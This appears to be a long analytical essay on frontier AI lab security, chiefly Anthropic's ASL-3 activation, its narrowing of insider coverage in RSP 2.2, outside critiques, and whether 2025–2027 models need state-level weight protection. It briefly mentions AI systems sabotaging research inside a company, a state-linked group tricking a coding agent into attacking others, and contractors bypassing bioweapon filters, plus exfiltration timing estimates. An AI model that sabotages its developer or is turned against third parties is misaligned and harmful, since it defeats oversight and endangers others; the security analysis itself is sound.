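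## Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 security and its exclusion of insiders

On 22 May 2025, fifteen months before OpenAI paused its work on Astra, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections because its testing had not resolved whether the model needed them. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic specified which attackers the protections had to withstand, but it had narrowed that list since 2023, most recently eight days before activating the protections.

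### From "some defense" against states to a list of attackers

In version 1.0 of its RSP, published in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that a laboratory at ASL-3 should harden its security against non-state attackers and "provide some defense against state-level attackers". The second requirement set no minimum, since almost any precaution gives some defence. Under the policy, staff would reach the weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them, sensitive actions would need more than one person, and staff computers would run only approved software. Anthropic also promised a fuller list of measures once RAND had published its report on weight security. RAND published the report in May 2024, but Anthropic had not published the list when it replaced the policy that October.

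Version 2.0 dropped most of the specified measures and instead required Anthropic to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers it named were the same as in version 2.2, except for insiders, and included untargeted state programmes but not targeted ones. The policy had previously required some defence against targeted state operations and now required none, though Anthropic's changelog recorded this as a clarification.

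The new version was easier to audit in one respect, because an auditor can check whether a company would stop a criminal group, but not whether it has provided "some" defence. One critic objected to the loss of detail but later withdrew the objection, reasoning that a company that commits to particular measures years ahead may spend money on the wrong ones. Alongside version 2.0, Anthropic published a non-binding description of its ASL-3 plans, which included several clearance levels for staff, sweeps of offices for listening devices, and decoy model weights to expose intruders.

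### The warning with Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under its weaker ASL-2 protections. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic's report accompanying the May activation, the model was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold for ASL-2. But it had improved on tests that stand in for steps in making a biological weapon, and Anthropic expected later models to be near or over the threshold soon.

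After that launch, Anthropic decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 even if it had not yet determined that the model needed it. It wanted the protections working before they became necessary, and it expected to find faults that it could fix only with the protections in use. This is a small-scale example of the case for building security early. Acting early worked here because a software company can install most of the measures in months.

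Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on the weapons tests, including one on acquiring viruses. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from it saw more worrying behaviour, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, released the same day, had improved much less, and Anthropic did not think it was near the threshold. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the release, quotes a TIME interview with Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan. Kaplan said of a novice synthesising something like COVID that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

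Anthropic described the activation as precautionary and kept open the option of returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further tests cleared it. It explained the decision in two somewhat different ways. In the announcement, Anthropic wrote that the RSP allowed it to deploy a model under a higher standard than it was sure the model needed, which makes the decision sound voluntary. In the longer report, it wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. Version 2.2 of the RSP counted an unresolved result as a crossing, so by that account ASL-3 was compulsory. The difference matters for the later argument about whether Anthropic complied with its own policy.

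### The controls

Anthropic considered six methods of attack. An attacker might get in through employees' devices, suppliers, physical break-ins or cloud systems, and once inside might expand limited access or send data out. Anthropic reported more than 100 controls against these methods beyond those it already had for ASL-2.

Two-party approval is the control that most directly protects the weights. To get access, an employee must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and have a second person approve the request in real time. The access expires automatically. A thief who takes over one employee's account therefore still has to deceive or recruit someone else.

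Other controls protect the surrounding systems. Staff computers run only software on an approved list, which stops simple malware. Changes to the most sensitive code need extra reviews and a cryptographic signature that identifies who made them. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes so that these requirements don't slow engineers too much. Decoy systems help reveal intruders. Outside companies that host Anthropic's models must provide equivalent protection, including approval controls, audit logs and safeguards against their own insiders.

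Anthropic had expected 5 to 10% of its employees to work on the ASL-3 Security Standard. When it claimed this higher level of protection, it reported 5.2%, barely within that range. A year earlier, it had put the share working on "security-adjacent areas" at around 8%. The two counts may use different definitions, and a fast-growing company can hire many security staff while their share falls.

Anthropic wrote that the programme's first implementation would almost certainly not be perfect. Its list of next steps began with reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to the controls, so some existed. External auditors had already suggested important improvements to the design. The report is good evidence of which controls Anthropic installed, but it contains no results from the simulated attacks that Anthropic commissioned, so it is weak evidence of how well those controls would stop a capable criminal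 group.

### Limits on outbound data

Most of the controls are common in companies that take security seriously. One control, which Anthropic considered more experimental, limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. The SL5 Standard proposes a similar cap.

The time needed to copy a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 100 megabits a second it takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. At one megabit a second it takes about 93 days. A thief can shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely. Reducing it to a quarter of its size cuts the copying time by three quarters but makes the model somewhat less capable.

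| Outbound limit | One terabyte | The same model shrunk to a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 23 days |

The bandwidth limit gives Anthropic's staff time to notice a theft. If they spot unusual traffic within two days, a thief limited to one megabit a second has copied about 2% of the full file, which is nearly useless without the rest. At 100 megabits a second, the thief would have finished in 22 hours. A careful thief would also use only part of the allowance, to blend in with ordinary traffic. Using a tenth of a 100-megabit limit would stretch the theft to more than nine days, which is still short enough to succeed if nobody is monitoring the traffic.

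Anthropic called its limits preliminary and published neither the speeds they allow nor the size of its models, so outsiders can't tell which row applies. It expected the limits would eventually become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise compromised its systems. It described them as a step towards networks with no outside connection, which it thought it might one day need.

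A limit on network traffic does not stop a person from carrying the weights out of the building, since a terabyte fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Preventing this depends on controls over the people who can reach the machines. The change Anthropic made on 14 May concerns those controls.

### What version 2.2 changed

The change was in a footnote to the words "internal employees" in the list of attackers that ASL-3 covers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), in force from 31 March, Anthropic promised controls to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In Version 2.2, it promised controls against "basic insider risk" and excluded both sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

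Anthropic defined the two kinds of insider by their access. A basic insider "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights", while a sophisticated insider "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to such systems. The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because an employee with no hacking skill counts as sophisticated if their job lets them request access. The definitions also overlap, since an engineer who could request access but has not done so fits both.

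| RSP version | Outside attackers covered at ASL-3 | Insiders covered at ASL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Non-state attackers, with "some defense" against states | Insider threats in general, through multi-party controls and encouragement to report risks |
| 2.0 and 2.1, October 2024 and March 2025 | Named non-state groups and untargeted state programmes | Most insiders, excluding highly sophisticated ones working for a state |
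| 2.2, May 2025 | The same | Only staff without access to systems that process weights |

The change in May mainly affected employees with access who act for themselves, for a criminal group or for a rival company. Anthropic had promised protection against most of them and no longer did. Foreign agencies' recruits were already largely excluded, because the main text of version 2.1 put out of scope any state programme that targeted Anthropic through "insider compromise".

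Despite the exclusion, these employees still face controls such as two-party approval, which applies to the people who can request access to the weights. But Anthropic no longer had to show that such controls would be enough to stop them. In the activation announcement, it promised to keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

### Anthropic's reason

Anthropic called the change a "minor revision" in its public version history. It gave its reasons at the end of the changelog to version 2.2. The reasons differ for the two capability thresholds that required ASL-3 security.

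For CBRN-3, Anthropic argued that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft to give large numbers of people a model without safeguards. It added that the "relatively small number" of staff able to steal a model made little difference to the risk. For AI R&D-4, it said its main concern was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally doesn't depend on theft.

The argument about CBRN-3 is sound for an employee who steals the model and keeps it, because one more person with an unguarded model adds little to the danger. It is much weaker for an employee who publishes the weights, because everyone then has the model permanently, whereas Anthropic can fix a jailbreak. The argument therefore works only if insiders who steal the model are very unlikely to publish or sell it.

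The argument that theft is a minor route to this kind of harm applies equally to engineers and criminal syndicates, yet Anthropic kept syndicates in scope. Part of the reason must be that engineers have to work with the weights, and it is much harder to stop people with legitimate access from stealing them than to keep strangers out. An Anthropic employee later added in an online discussion that the company has its own interest in keeping this group small and vetting its members, so formal requirements add less. These are reasonable grounds for the exclusion, and Anthropic could have included them in the changelog.

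### Greenblatt's criticisms

Greenblatt published his criticism on 23 May, the day after the activation. He objected partly to the procedure, because he thought a company should not quietly lower a standard just before it has to meet it. He also argued that the change could greatly reduce security.

Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many employees the exclusion covers, because the policy does not explain what counts as a system that processes weights. Greenblatt guessed that it covers anyone who can work with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface, a group that could include much of the technical staff.

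The number of people with access to the weights matters because each one adds risk. Suppose each person has a one in a thousand chance each year of trying to steal them. The yearly chance of at least one attempt is about 5% with 50 such people, 39% with 500, and 86% with 2,000. If two-party approval stops nine attempts in ten, the chances of a successful theft fall to about 0.5%, 5% and 18%. These rates are invented, but they show that Anthropic's argument depends mostly on how many people its phrase "relatively small number" covers, which Anthropic did not publish.

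Greenblatt's point about outside attackers is the most damaging to the standard as a whole. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account or computer and using that employee's access. If Anthropic's defences can't stop a dishonest engineer, he doubted that they could stop a criminal group using an honest engineer's stolen access. ASL-3 was supposed to stop such groups.

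A hacker who controls an engineer's laptop lacks the engineer's physical security key, does not know which requests would look normal to a colleague, and may set off alarms for unfamiliar software. A company can therefore be better protected against stolen accounts than against the people who own them. But this difference disappears if the hacker waits until the engineer has obtained permission and then acts through the open session. Two-party approval would not help at that point, so the limit on outbound data would have to stop the theft.

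He also thought the exclusion weakened oversight within the company. Employees who understand security can judge it by asking how they would steal the weights themselves. If Anthropic doesn't aim to stop them, an employee who finds an easy way to do it has less to complain about, because the weakness doesn't breach the policy.

Greenblatt also disputed both of Anthropic's reasons, because a thief might let a stolen model spread or use it to speed up AI research. He accepted that weak insider protection was defensible for CBRN-3 alone, and objected mainly to relying on it for automated research.

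He also appreciated the new protections and the public record of changes. He did not think temporarily weaker security for Opus 4 was a big deal, because he guessed that current models without safeguards would cause around 50,000 expected deaths a year, which is terrible but not a threat to humanity's survival. He thought OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were about as likely as Opus 4 to have reached the ASL-3 threshold, and that they had much worse protection.

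### Whether Anthropic had been out of compliance

Greenblatt also raised the possibility that Anthropic changed the footnote because its security did not meet the old one. Version 2.1 required ASL-3 security once Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic could no longer rule this out for Opus 4 before 14 May, it had to meet the older, broader promise at that time or use interim measures.

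Version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy kept the broader promise on 31 March. Anthropic narrowed it on 14 May, eight days before the release. The changelog gives a reason for the new scope but not for the timing. Changes to the policy need the approval of Anthropic's board in consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on such decisions, so the company had probably been preparing the change for some time before 14 May.

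The claim that Anthropic ever failed the old standard is an inference, and Greenblatt listed several ways in which it might have complied throughout. Its measures might have satisfied the broader promise temporarily but been too expensive to keep up, or it might have deleted every copy outside secure storage until the new version took effect. A late security review might have found a gap that Anthropic covered with temporary measures. Anthropic might also have decided only after 14 May, within eight days of the release, that it could not clear Opus 4.

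Another innocent explanation is that "most insider risk" is hard to certify because it has no definition. Before deploying a model under ASL-3, Anthropic had to write a report showing that it met each requirement, and it may not have noticed the problem until it tried. An engineer writing that report in April would have had good reason to ask for clearer wording, though Anthropic could have clarified the requirement without weakening it.

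How suspicious the timing looks depends on how often a compliant company would make the same change. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% chance that Anthropic's security fell short of the old promise, and thinks a company that had fallen short would make such a change half the time. If a compliant company would make it 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to about 56%. If a compliant company would make it 30% of the time, perhaps because certification exposes vague wording, the estimate should rise only to about 29%. With these invented figures, the observer has reason to ask Anthropic for an explanation but not to treat a breach as established.

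Anthropic could settle the question by publishing the dates when it reached its conclusion about Opus 4 and when it completed the new controls. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy provided for an outside review about once a year, but the review covered only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its security was good enough. Staff could also anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, but the officer was responsible for the decision they would be questioning. Anthropic had promised a separate route to the board for complaints about the officer.

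### The dispute over whether ASL-4 had been defined

Anthropic faced a separate accusation about ASL-4, the next level up. In its 2023 policy, it had promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Obsolete reported that Anthropic had released an ASL-3 model without publicly defining ASL-4, while announcing that it had ruled out the need for that level.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated because the company had changed the meaning of its safety levels in October 2024. The levels had previously described both models and safeguards, but now described only safeguards. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that Anthropic had originally also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests that would reveal a model approaching the next level, before it trained an ASL-3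 model.

Both sides were partly right, because "ASL-4" can mean a threshold, a test or a set of safeguards. Anthropic had defined the thresholds for weapons (CBRN-4) and automated research (AI R&D-5), and it had tested Opus 4 against the ASL-4 thresholds before release. But it had not defined the safeguards. For ASL-4 security, it had written only that the standard "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries", and it promised details in a later update. The numbering seems to have confused even Anthropic's staff. One employee who called the accusation false named AI R&D-4 as an ASL-4 threshold, although version 2.2 required only ASL-3 security there.

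Anthropic had dropped the old promise openly, though not prominently. In the changelog for version 2.1, it explained that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and that it would instead reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a reasonable way to organise tests, since a company can conclude that a model doesn't need state-level protection without knowing what that protection consists of. But it is a poor way to organise construction, because a company can't order chips or design a building for a standard it has not written.

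Obsolete objected more broadly that a company can withdraw a commitment whenever it likes. Anthropic's spokesperson disagreed, citing the role of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The need for their approval makes sudden changes harder, but nobody outside the company can block one.

### Whether cloud providers' staff are insiders

The definition of an insider became important again in November 2025, when Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of the debate about AI safety takes place, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. His premise was that weights are no safer than the companies that host them. Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In version 2.2 of its policy, it had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, with no exception for teams at those companies. Habryka thought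 that such a team, with an executive's backing, would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines, and concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach.

Anthropic's first answer came from an employee, who wrote in the discussion that followed that the 14 May update had put this threat out of scope. He read "insider" to include people at partner companies, as the US cybersecurity agency CISA does. He also doubted that these companies employed people to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such theft with AI at its current level. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, responded separately about the security of cloud partners.

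Habryka also thought a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that at least one of the three companies had a capable team at about 50%, and the chance that any of them would think an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%. Critics replied that a theft would be a serious crime and that the thief would lose far more than it gained. Habryka compared it to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, in which a large company also took an enormous legal risk for a commercial advantage. In any case, Anthropic had not promised protection only against attackers who were likely to try.

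The text of the policy mostly favours Habryka's reading. The scope of the footnote on insiders depends on the words "internal employees", and Anthropic covered partners in a separate requirement to document how models would meet the standard in "third-party environments". Habryka had asked between five and fifteen people for their reading, some with a background in security, and none outside Anthropic shared the employee's. He estimated that the employee's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas the people he asked had expected 50 to 100.

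The employee then narrowed his position. He had taken sophisticated insiders to mean people authorised to access the weights, and he doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had such authorisation. He had asked colleagues why the footnote referred to "systems that process model weights", but still did not know. On his reading, a technician at a cloud company who could reach the machines but had no permission to use the weights was in scope after all. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against such people, but he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

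The dispute then turned from wording to engineering. A defender of the cloud companies cited Amazon's Nitro System, the hardware and software that separates Amazon's customers from one another and from Amazon. Amazon designed it with no way for its own staff, however senior, to read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine these claims. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited physical access to a machine have a long record of defeating such protections, and that Anthropic had itself published a paper on what data centres would need to resist them.

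A review of Nitro's design is good evidence that an Amazon administrator can't simply log in and copy the weights. An espionage team with an executive's support could open the machine and attach its own equipment, and the review is little evidence of protection against that. In 2026, the designers of commercial chip protections did not claim to withstand such an attack. Habryka's conclusion that Anthropic falls short against it is plausible, but he inferred it from the general weakness of hardware, not from knowledge of Anthropic's arrangements with its partners.

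The exchange also bears on Greenblatt's question about how many people the exclusion covers. If Anthropic applies the definition as its employee understood it, the excluded group is smaller than the footnote allows, and possibly much smaller than Greenblatt feared. But a standard is hard to audit against when an informed member of staff understood it differently from its text. The employee said he would push for clearer or revised wording, but doubted that the policy should include so much detail.

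### Insiders in the current policy

Anthropic rewrote the RSP three months later. In the current version, 3.4, its SL4 recommendation to the industry includes protection against the employees with the highest access, whom version 2.2 left out. Anthropic therefore now accepts that a company needs this protection at some level of capability.

Anthropic's plans for itself are weaker. It plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but it could do so without covering sophisticated insiders, since the standard it activated in May 2025 did not cover them. The logs it plans for automated research may deter an employee from stealing model weights and help identify a thief, but they prevent a theft only if someone reacts before the copied weights leave its systems.

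The exclusion also makes Anthropic's standard harder to compare with RAND's. SL3 requires protection against insiders with access, so a developer could meet the ASL-3 Security Standard in version 2.2 without reaching SL3, despite the similar names.

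## Whether models of 2025 to 2027 already warrant defence against states

Anthropic left targeted state operations out of its ASL-3 standard in May 2025 because it expected states to gain little from the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since built much stronger models, but the press reports of December 2026 still put both companies' security at or just below SL3. Whether this level of security is too low depends on what a state could do with today's weights and what the next models will add before better protection can be built.

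### Who wants state-level protection, and when

Some writers called for protection against states well before any model clearly needed it. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* that AI might automate AI research by about 2027. He wanted developers to begin a crash programme immediately, because protection that can withstand a state takes years to build. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, China steals the weights of the leading American model in February 2027, when the model has roughly tripled the speed of its developer's algorithmic progress. These writers argued that protection has to suit the models that will exist when it is finished. Neither work is evidence of what models could do when it was published.

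Arnold (2025), a political scientist, made a similar case in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, published in War on the Rocks, a magazine for national security professionals. He compares companies working towards human-level AI to private nuclear facilities. He would leave low-risk models unregulated. High-risk models would run in secure, government-audited data centres with security-cleared staff, and the law would treat them as state secrets. He relies heavily on an April 2025 report by the company Gladstone AI for the claim that Chinese intelligence probably already has access to model weights. No confirmed public case supports this claim, though the lack of one is weak evidence against it.

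People who say that protection is needed now want different things. The SL5 task force wants American laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. This is a reason to order chips and design buildings now, whether or not any current model needs SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap* goes further, asking companies to protect their riskiest internal models against at least OC4 operations straight away. The Cipher Brief's article also concentrates on unreleased models, but it mostly calls for government help. It recommends that agencies share classified warnings and publish voluntary guidelines, and that the president designate AI as critical infrastructure.

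Greenblatt thinks that developers need state-level protection soon, when models can automate part of AI research. In May 2025 he wrote that current risks were not existentially high. He guessed that a model just past the AI R&D-4 threshold would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast, which he already considered a big deal. He feared that version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy might not require ASL-4 security until research was about five times as fast.

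Anthropic's reasoning for the scope of ASL-3 is the clearest official statement that current models do not need defence against states. It rests on the uplift test, which Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, makes a weaker version of the argument. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a US House subcommittee that the cyber abilities of new models follow a long-standing trend, and that frontier AI "does not demand novel security practices". He defended established methods such as access controls and penetration testing, and took no position on RAND's levels. A developer could agree with him and still need SL4, because measures such as isolating networks and vetting staff are not novel, and governments have used them for decades.

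Anthropic has moved to a different position, that the strongest protection is warranted but one company may be unable to deliver it alone. In February 2026 it wrote that it had met the ASL-3 standard alone and at reasonable cost, but that the safeguards for higher levels might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". Two former US officials came to related conclusions that December. Brianna Rosen, who worked at the White House National Security Council, thinks the companies need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the government. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the laboratories could do a lot more themselves and the government should require it. Neuberger's point applies best to SL4, which a rich company can probably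 reach largely by its own efforts, and Rosen's applies best to SL5.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Someone can believe that Opus 4 did not need SL4, that Astra does, and that only a government can organise SL5. The remaining disagreement is about which models already warrant defence against states.

### What Claude Opus 4 offered a state in 2025

Anthropic's judgement about Opus 4 has held up fairly well for biological weapons. In September 2026 the company wrote that its 2025 models "were well below the threshold" at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. A state programme is such a user. Anthropic was assessing its own earlier judgement, but it had little to gain from a favourable verdict by then, because it admitted in the same report that it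 could no longer say this of its current models.

The judgement is weaker for cyber operations, for which the RSP set no threshold. The state-linked group that tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking other organisations had already found that year's models useful. But a state that can get most of the benefit through the public service has less reason to steal the weights. Theft would have added secrecy and freedom from account closures, which matter to a spy agency, but no new ability.

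Opus 4 would also have been of only modest value to a thief for AI research, since Anthropic concluded nine months later that even the stronger Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. Based on the evidence about the thief's own use, the uplift test therefore did not require SL4 for Opus 4.

The case changes if the weights spread after the theft. Greenblatt guesses that unguarded models would cause an expected 50,000 deaths a year. At $10 million a life, close to the figure US agencies use, that comes to $500 billion a year. The $400 million upgrade described earlier cuts a state's chance of theft by 12 percentage points. The table uses the $500 billion figure to show how likely a public leak after the theft would have to be to justify the upgrade's cost, if the leak were the only harm.

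| Assumption | Harm from a public leak | Chance of a leak after theft at which the upgrade pays |
|---|---|---|
| A full year of Greenblatt's estimate | $500 billion | 0.7% |
| Open-weight models catch up after six months | $250 billion | 1.3% |
| As above, and a 50% chance that an equal model leaks anyway | $125 billion | 2.7% |

These percentages are low. Greenblatt's estimate is only a guess, and dividing it by ten would raise the first break-even chance to about 7%. But a risk that is far from existential can still be large enough to justify better security. His remark that the risks of 2025 were not existentially high is a reason not to stop developing such models, but it doesn't show that SL3 was enough for them.

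In practice, no developer could have had SL4 ready for Opus 4 without starting years earlier. By May 2025, developers could realistically decide only whether to start building it for later models, and the evidence about Opus 4 had little bearing on that decision.

### What the models of 2026 would give a state

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, changed the argument about cyber operations. It was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network, from a first foothold to full control, though it failed in most of its attempts. According to Meserole, it was also the first to complete every task in Cybench, a widely used set of hacking tests, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack soon afterwards.

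A model that can carry out a long intrusion unaided is worth stealing because a thief can run many copies. A leading intelligence agency already has people who can break into a company, but only enough of them to attack a limited number of targets at once. The test does not show that the model can do anything those people cannot. The simulated network also had no staff defending it, so the model would probably do worse against a well-run bank or ministry. This evidence supports SL4, under the rule that a model needs it once it can do the work of skilled operators, but not SL5.

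Meserole is partly right that these abilities were on trend, but this does not weaken the case for protection. In early 2025, he notes, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering benchmark would reach 87% a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos reached 93%. A state gains the same from a stolen model whether or not anyone forecast its abilities. If they were predictable, developers had more warning and so less excuse for being unready. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a working attack had fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours, and that AI probably contributed.

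New evidence on biological and chemical weapons came in June, when Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not reached its threshold for advanced weapons. Both statements can be true, because the current threshold requires a model to replace specialists of whom only a few hundred exist. But a stolen copy would have no safeguards, so the warning about uplift applies to it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have struggled to rule out that the model had reached CBRN-4, and a threshold that could not be ruled out counted as crossed.

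The phrase "well-resourced threat actors" does not specify which attackers Anthropic had in mind, and it may mean a private group with money and trained staff. The great powers would probably gain much less from the model than such a group. The statement is therefore good evidence that some attackers beyond the scope of ASL-3 would benefit, but weak evidence that these include the states best able to steal the model.

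Restricting who could use Mythos 5 did little to protect its weights. According to the blog rud.is (2026), Mythos 5, which only invited customers may use, has the same weights as Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic sells to the public. Fable 5 adds classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5. Because a popular product runs on many machines, these weights may also be among Anthropic's most widely copied internally. A separate model, known as Model 2, was more capable. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company called it a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 and said staff used it heavily to write software and automate engineering.

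In cyber operations, the strongest evidence that models already warrant defence against states is OpenAI's decision in September to classify GPT-6 Astra as Critical. Such a model warrants SL4 under both the uplift test and the interest test, but the published tests don't settle whether it also needs SL5. A few elite teams can also find flaws like the two that Astra found in Chrome's V8 engine. A state might still make stealing the model a top priority so that it could find such flaws faster and in many more targets.

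The advantage from stealing a model would be temporary. In *China's AI runs on American chips*, 80,000 Hours reported in December 2026 that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, and that it expects a Chinese equal to Mythos within months. If a Chinese agency had stolen Mythos Preview when Anthropic began using it internally, at least six weeks before the announcement, it could have had an ability that China otherwise lacked for about eight months. Stealing the same weights in December would have gained it much less, but it could renew the advantage by stealing the newest model.

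Results on research speed are evidence against the need for defence against states, at least until the autumn of 2026. In September 2026, two months before it declared its automated-research threshold met, Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the speed of its research. A thief in September would thus have gained a very capable research assistant, but not one that doubled the speed of research. However, the finding is of little use for judging what a weaker developer would gain, because Anthropic measured the effect on its own staff, who are among the best in the field. A laboratory with fewer experienced engineers might gain more from the same model, or less if it lacked the chips to run experiments.

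### The warning about encryption

An NSA statement on 2 December 2026 suggested that frontier models could be more valuable to an intelligence agency. According to Daily Sabah, the NSA said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, but it and other US officials said in a joint statement that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Gupta goes further, saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had developed software capable of breaking some encryption standards. The NSA's wording is the safer guide, since it does not specify which standards are at risk or how practical an attack would be.

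The main job of signals intelligence agencies is to read other countries' secrets. They also store encrypted messages that they hope to read later, and the NSA warned that adversaries were already doing this. A method for breaking a common form of encryption might therefore be more valuable to them than many ordinary intrusions. If a model produced such a method, the interest test would point towards SL5 even if the model's scores for biology and research had not changed.

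But a thief might not need the weights, because a discovery in mathematics fits in a document that someone can copy or partly memorise. An agency that stole the notes would have the result already, whereas the model would give it only a chance of finding the result again, perhaps after a great deal of computing. SL5 protection for weights would not prevent the theft of notes unless the company gave its research records the same protection. The warning is therefore a strong reason for state-level security at these companies, but a weaker reason for state-level security of weights in particular.

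### Who has tried to get in

Public evidence about attackers in 2026 concerns misuse and insiders more than attempts to copy weights. In its September threat intelligence report, Anthropic (2026) described suspected state-sponsored groups among those misusing its models. Apart from one distillation campaign, none of the cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This might mean that state groups were content with older models, that the restrictions on the new ones worked, or that Anthropic failed to detect misuse of the new ones. If the restrictions worked, they made the weights more valuable to steal, because theft is the only way around them.

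Insiders have been the more visible problem. In early October police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Mint's *AI national security threat*. Prosecutors allege that he had also photographed other rooms. The article mentions no link to a foreign state and no attempt to take the weights. It also reports that in January a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Neither case involves a model file, but both involve insiders, and ASL-3 in version 2.2 did not cover the insiders best placed to take weights.

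The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives more detail on what was probably the April 2026 contractor breach of Mythos Preview. A few workers at data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, and had access to Mythos Preview without the filters for biological requests for about two weeks. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out, and nobody took weights or entered its core networks.

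### Forecasts for 2027

No one can test a model of 2027 yet, so the case for that year depends on forecasts. Those with the shortest timelines come from people who want early protection. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that many people predict AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level ability, within one to three years. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says a jump in biological ability as large as Mythos Preview's jump in hacking is plausible within six to twelve months. It considers this more worrying than the cyber case, since vaccines and disease surveillance take longer to improve than software. Anthropic's November announcement is also a forecast, and the company had reason to make it carefully because it told investors.

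If the four-month doubling of task length continues, models will handle tasks of about three weeks by March 2027 and nine weeks by September, according to the earlier calendar. Meserole also expects the trends to continue but draws calmer conclusions. Governments and developers could also deliberately slow progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause but proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. Such limits would delay the date when weights become most dangerous and give builders more time.

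The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will transform the economy over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly and many tasks are hard to automate safely. They may well be right about hospitals and factories, but their argument applies less to a stolen model. An intelligence agency can use one to find software flaws without waiting for the rest of the economy to reorganise, and it can tolerate errors that a hospital could not. Their view is relevant to AI research, where slow experiments may hold back progress even if models write all the code.

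Disagreement about 2027 matters less than it seems for the decision to start building. In an earlier invented example, ordering the items with long lead times for SL5 early was worthwhile if the chance of needing them was above about 29%. Suppose a fast forecast implies a 70% chance of needing SL5 and a slow one implies 10%. A developer that gives the fast forecast a weight of 31% or more should place the orders, even if it thinks the slow forecast is more likely to be right. It can do so without switching on the measures that slow research.

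AI 2027 sets the theft of a model's weights in February 2027, two months from now. By then, the scenario's American developer has a model that triples its rate of algorithmic progress, whereas Anthropic had not measured even a doubling in September. The scenario's picture of security has held up better, since its developer was also still working toward stronger protection when the theft occurred.

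### What early protection would cost

Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees reach the models. Gupta adds that these steps could slow development. No one has published a measurement of how much, but a delay can be compared with the leads between developers. Amodei estimates, in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, that leading US companies are often only a few months apart and that American models are generally six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. The six-week postponement of Anthropic's next training run would use up between 12% and 23% of the lead over China if rivals keep working at full speed.

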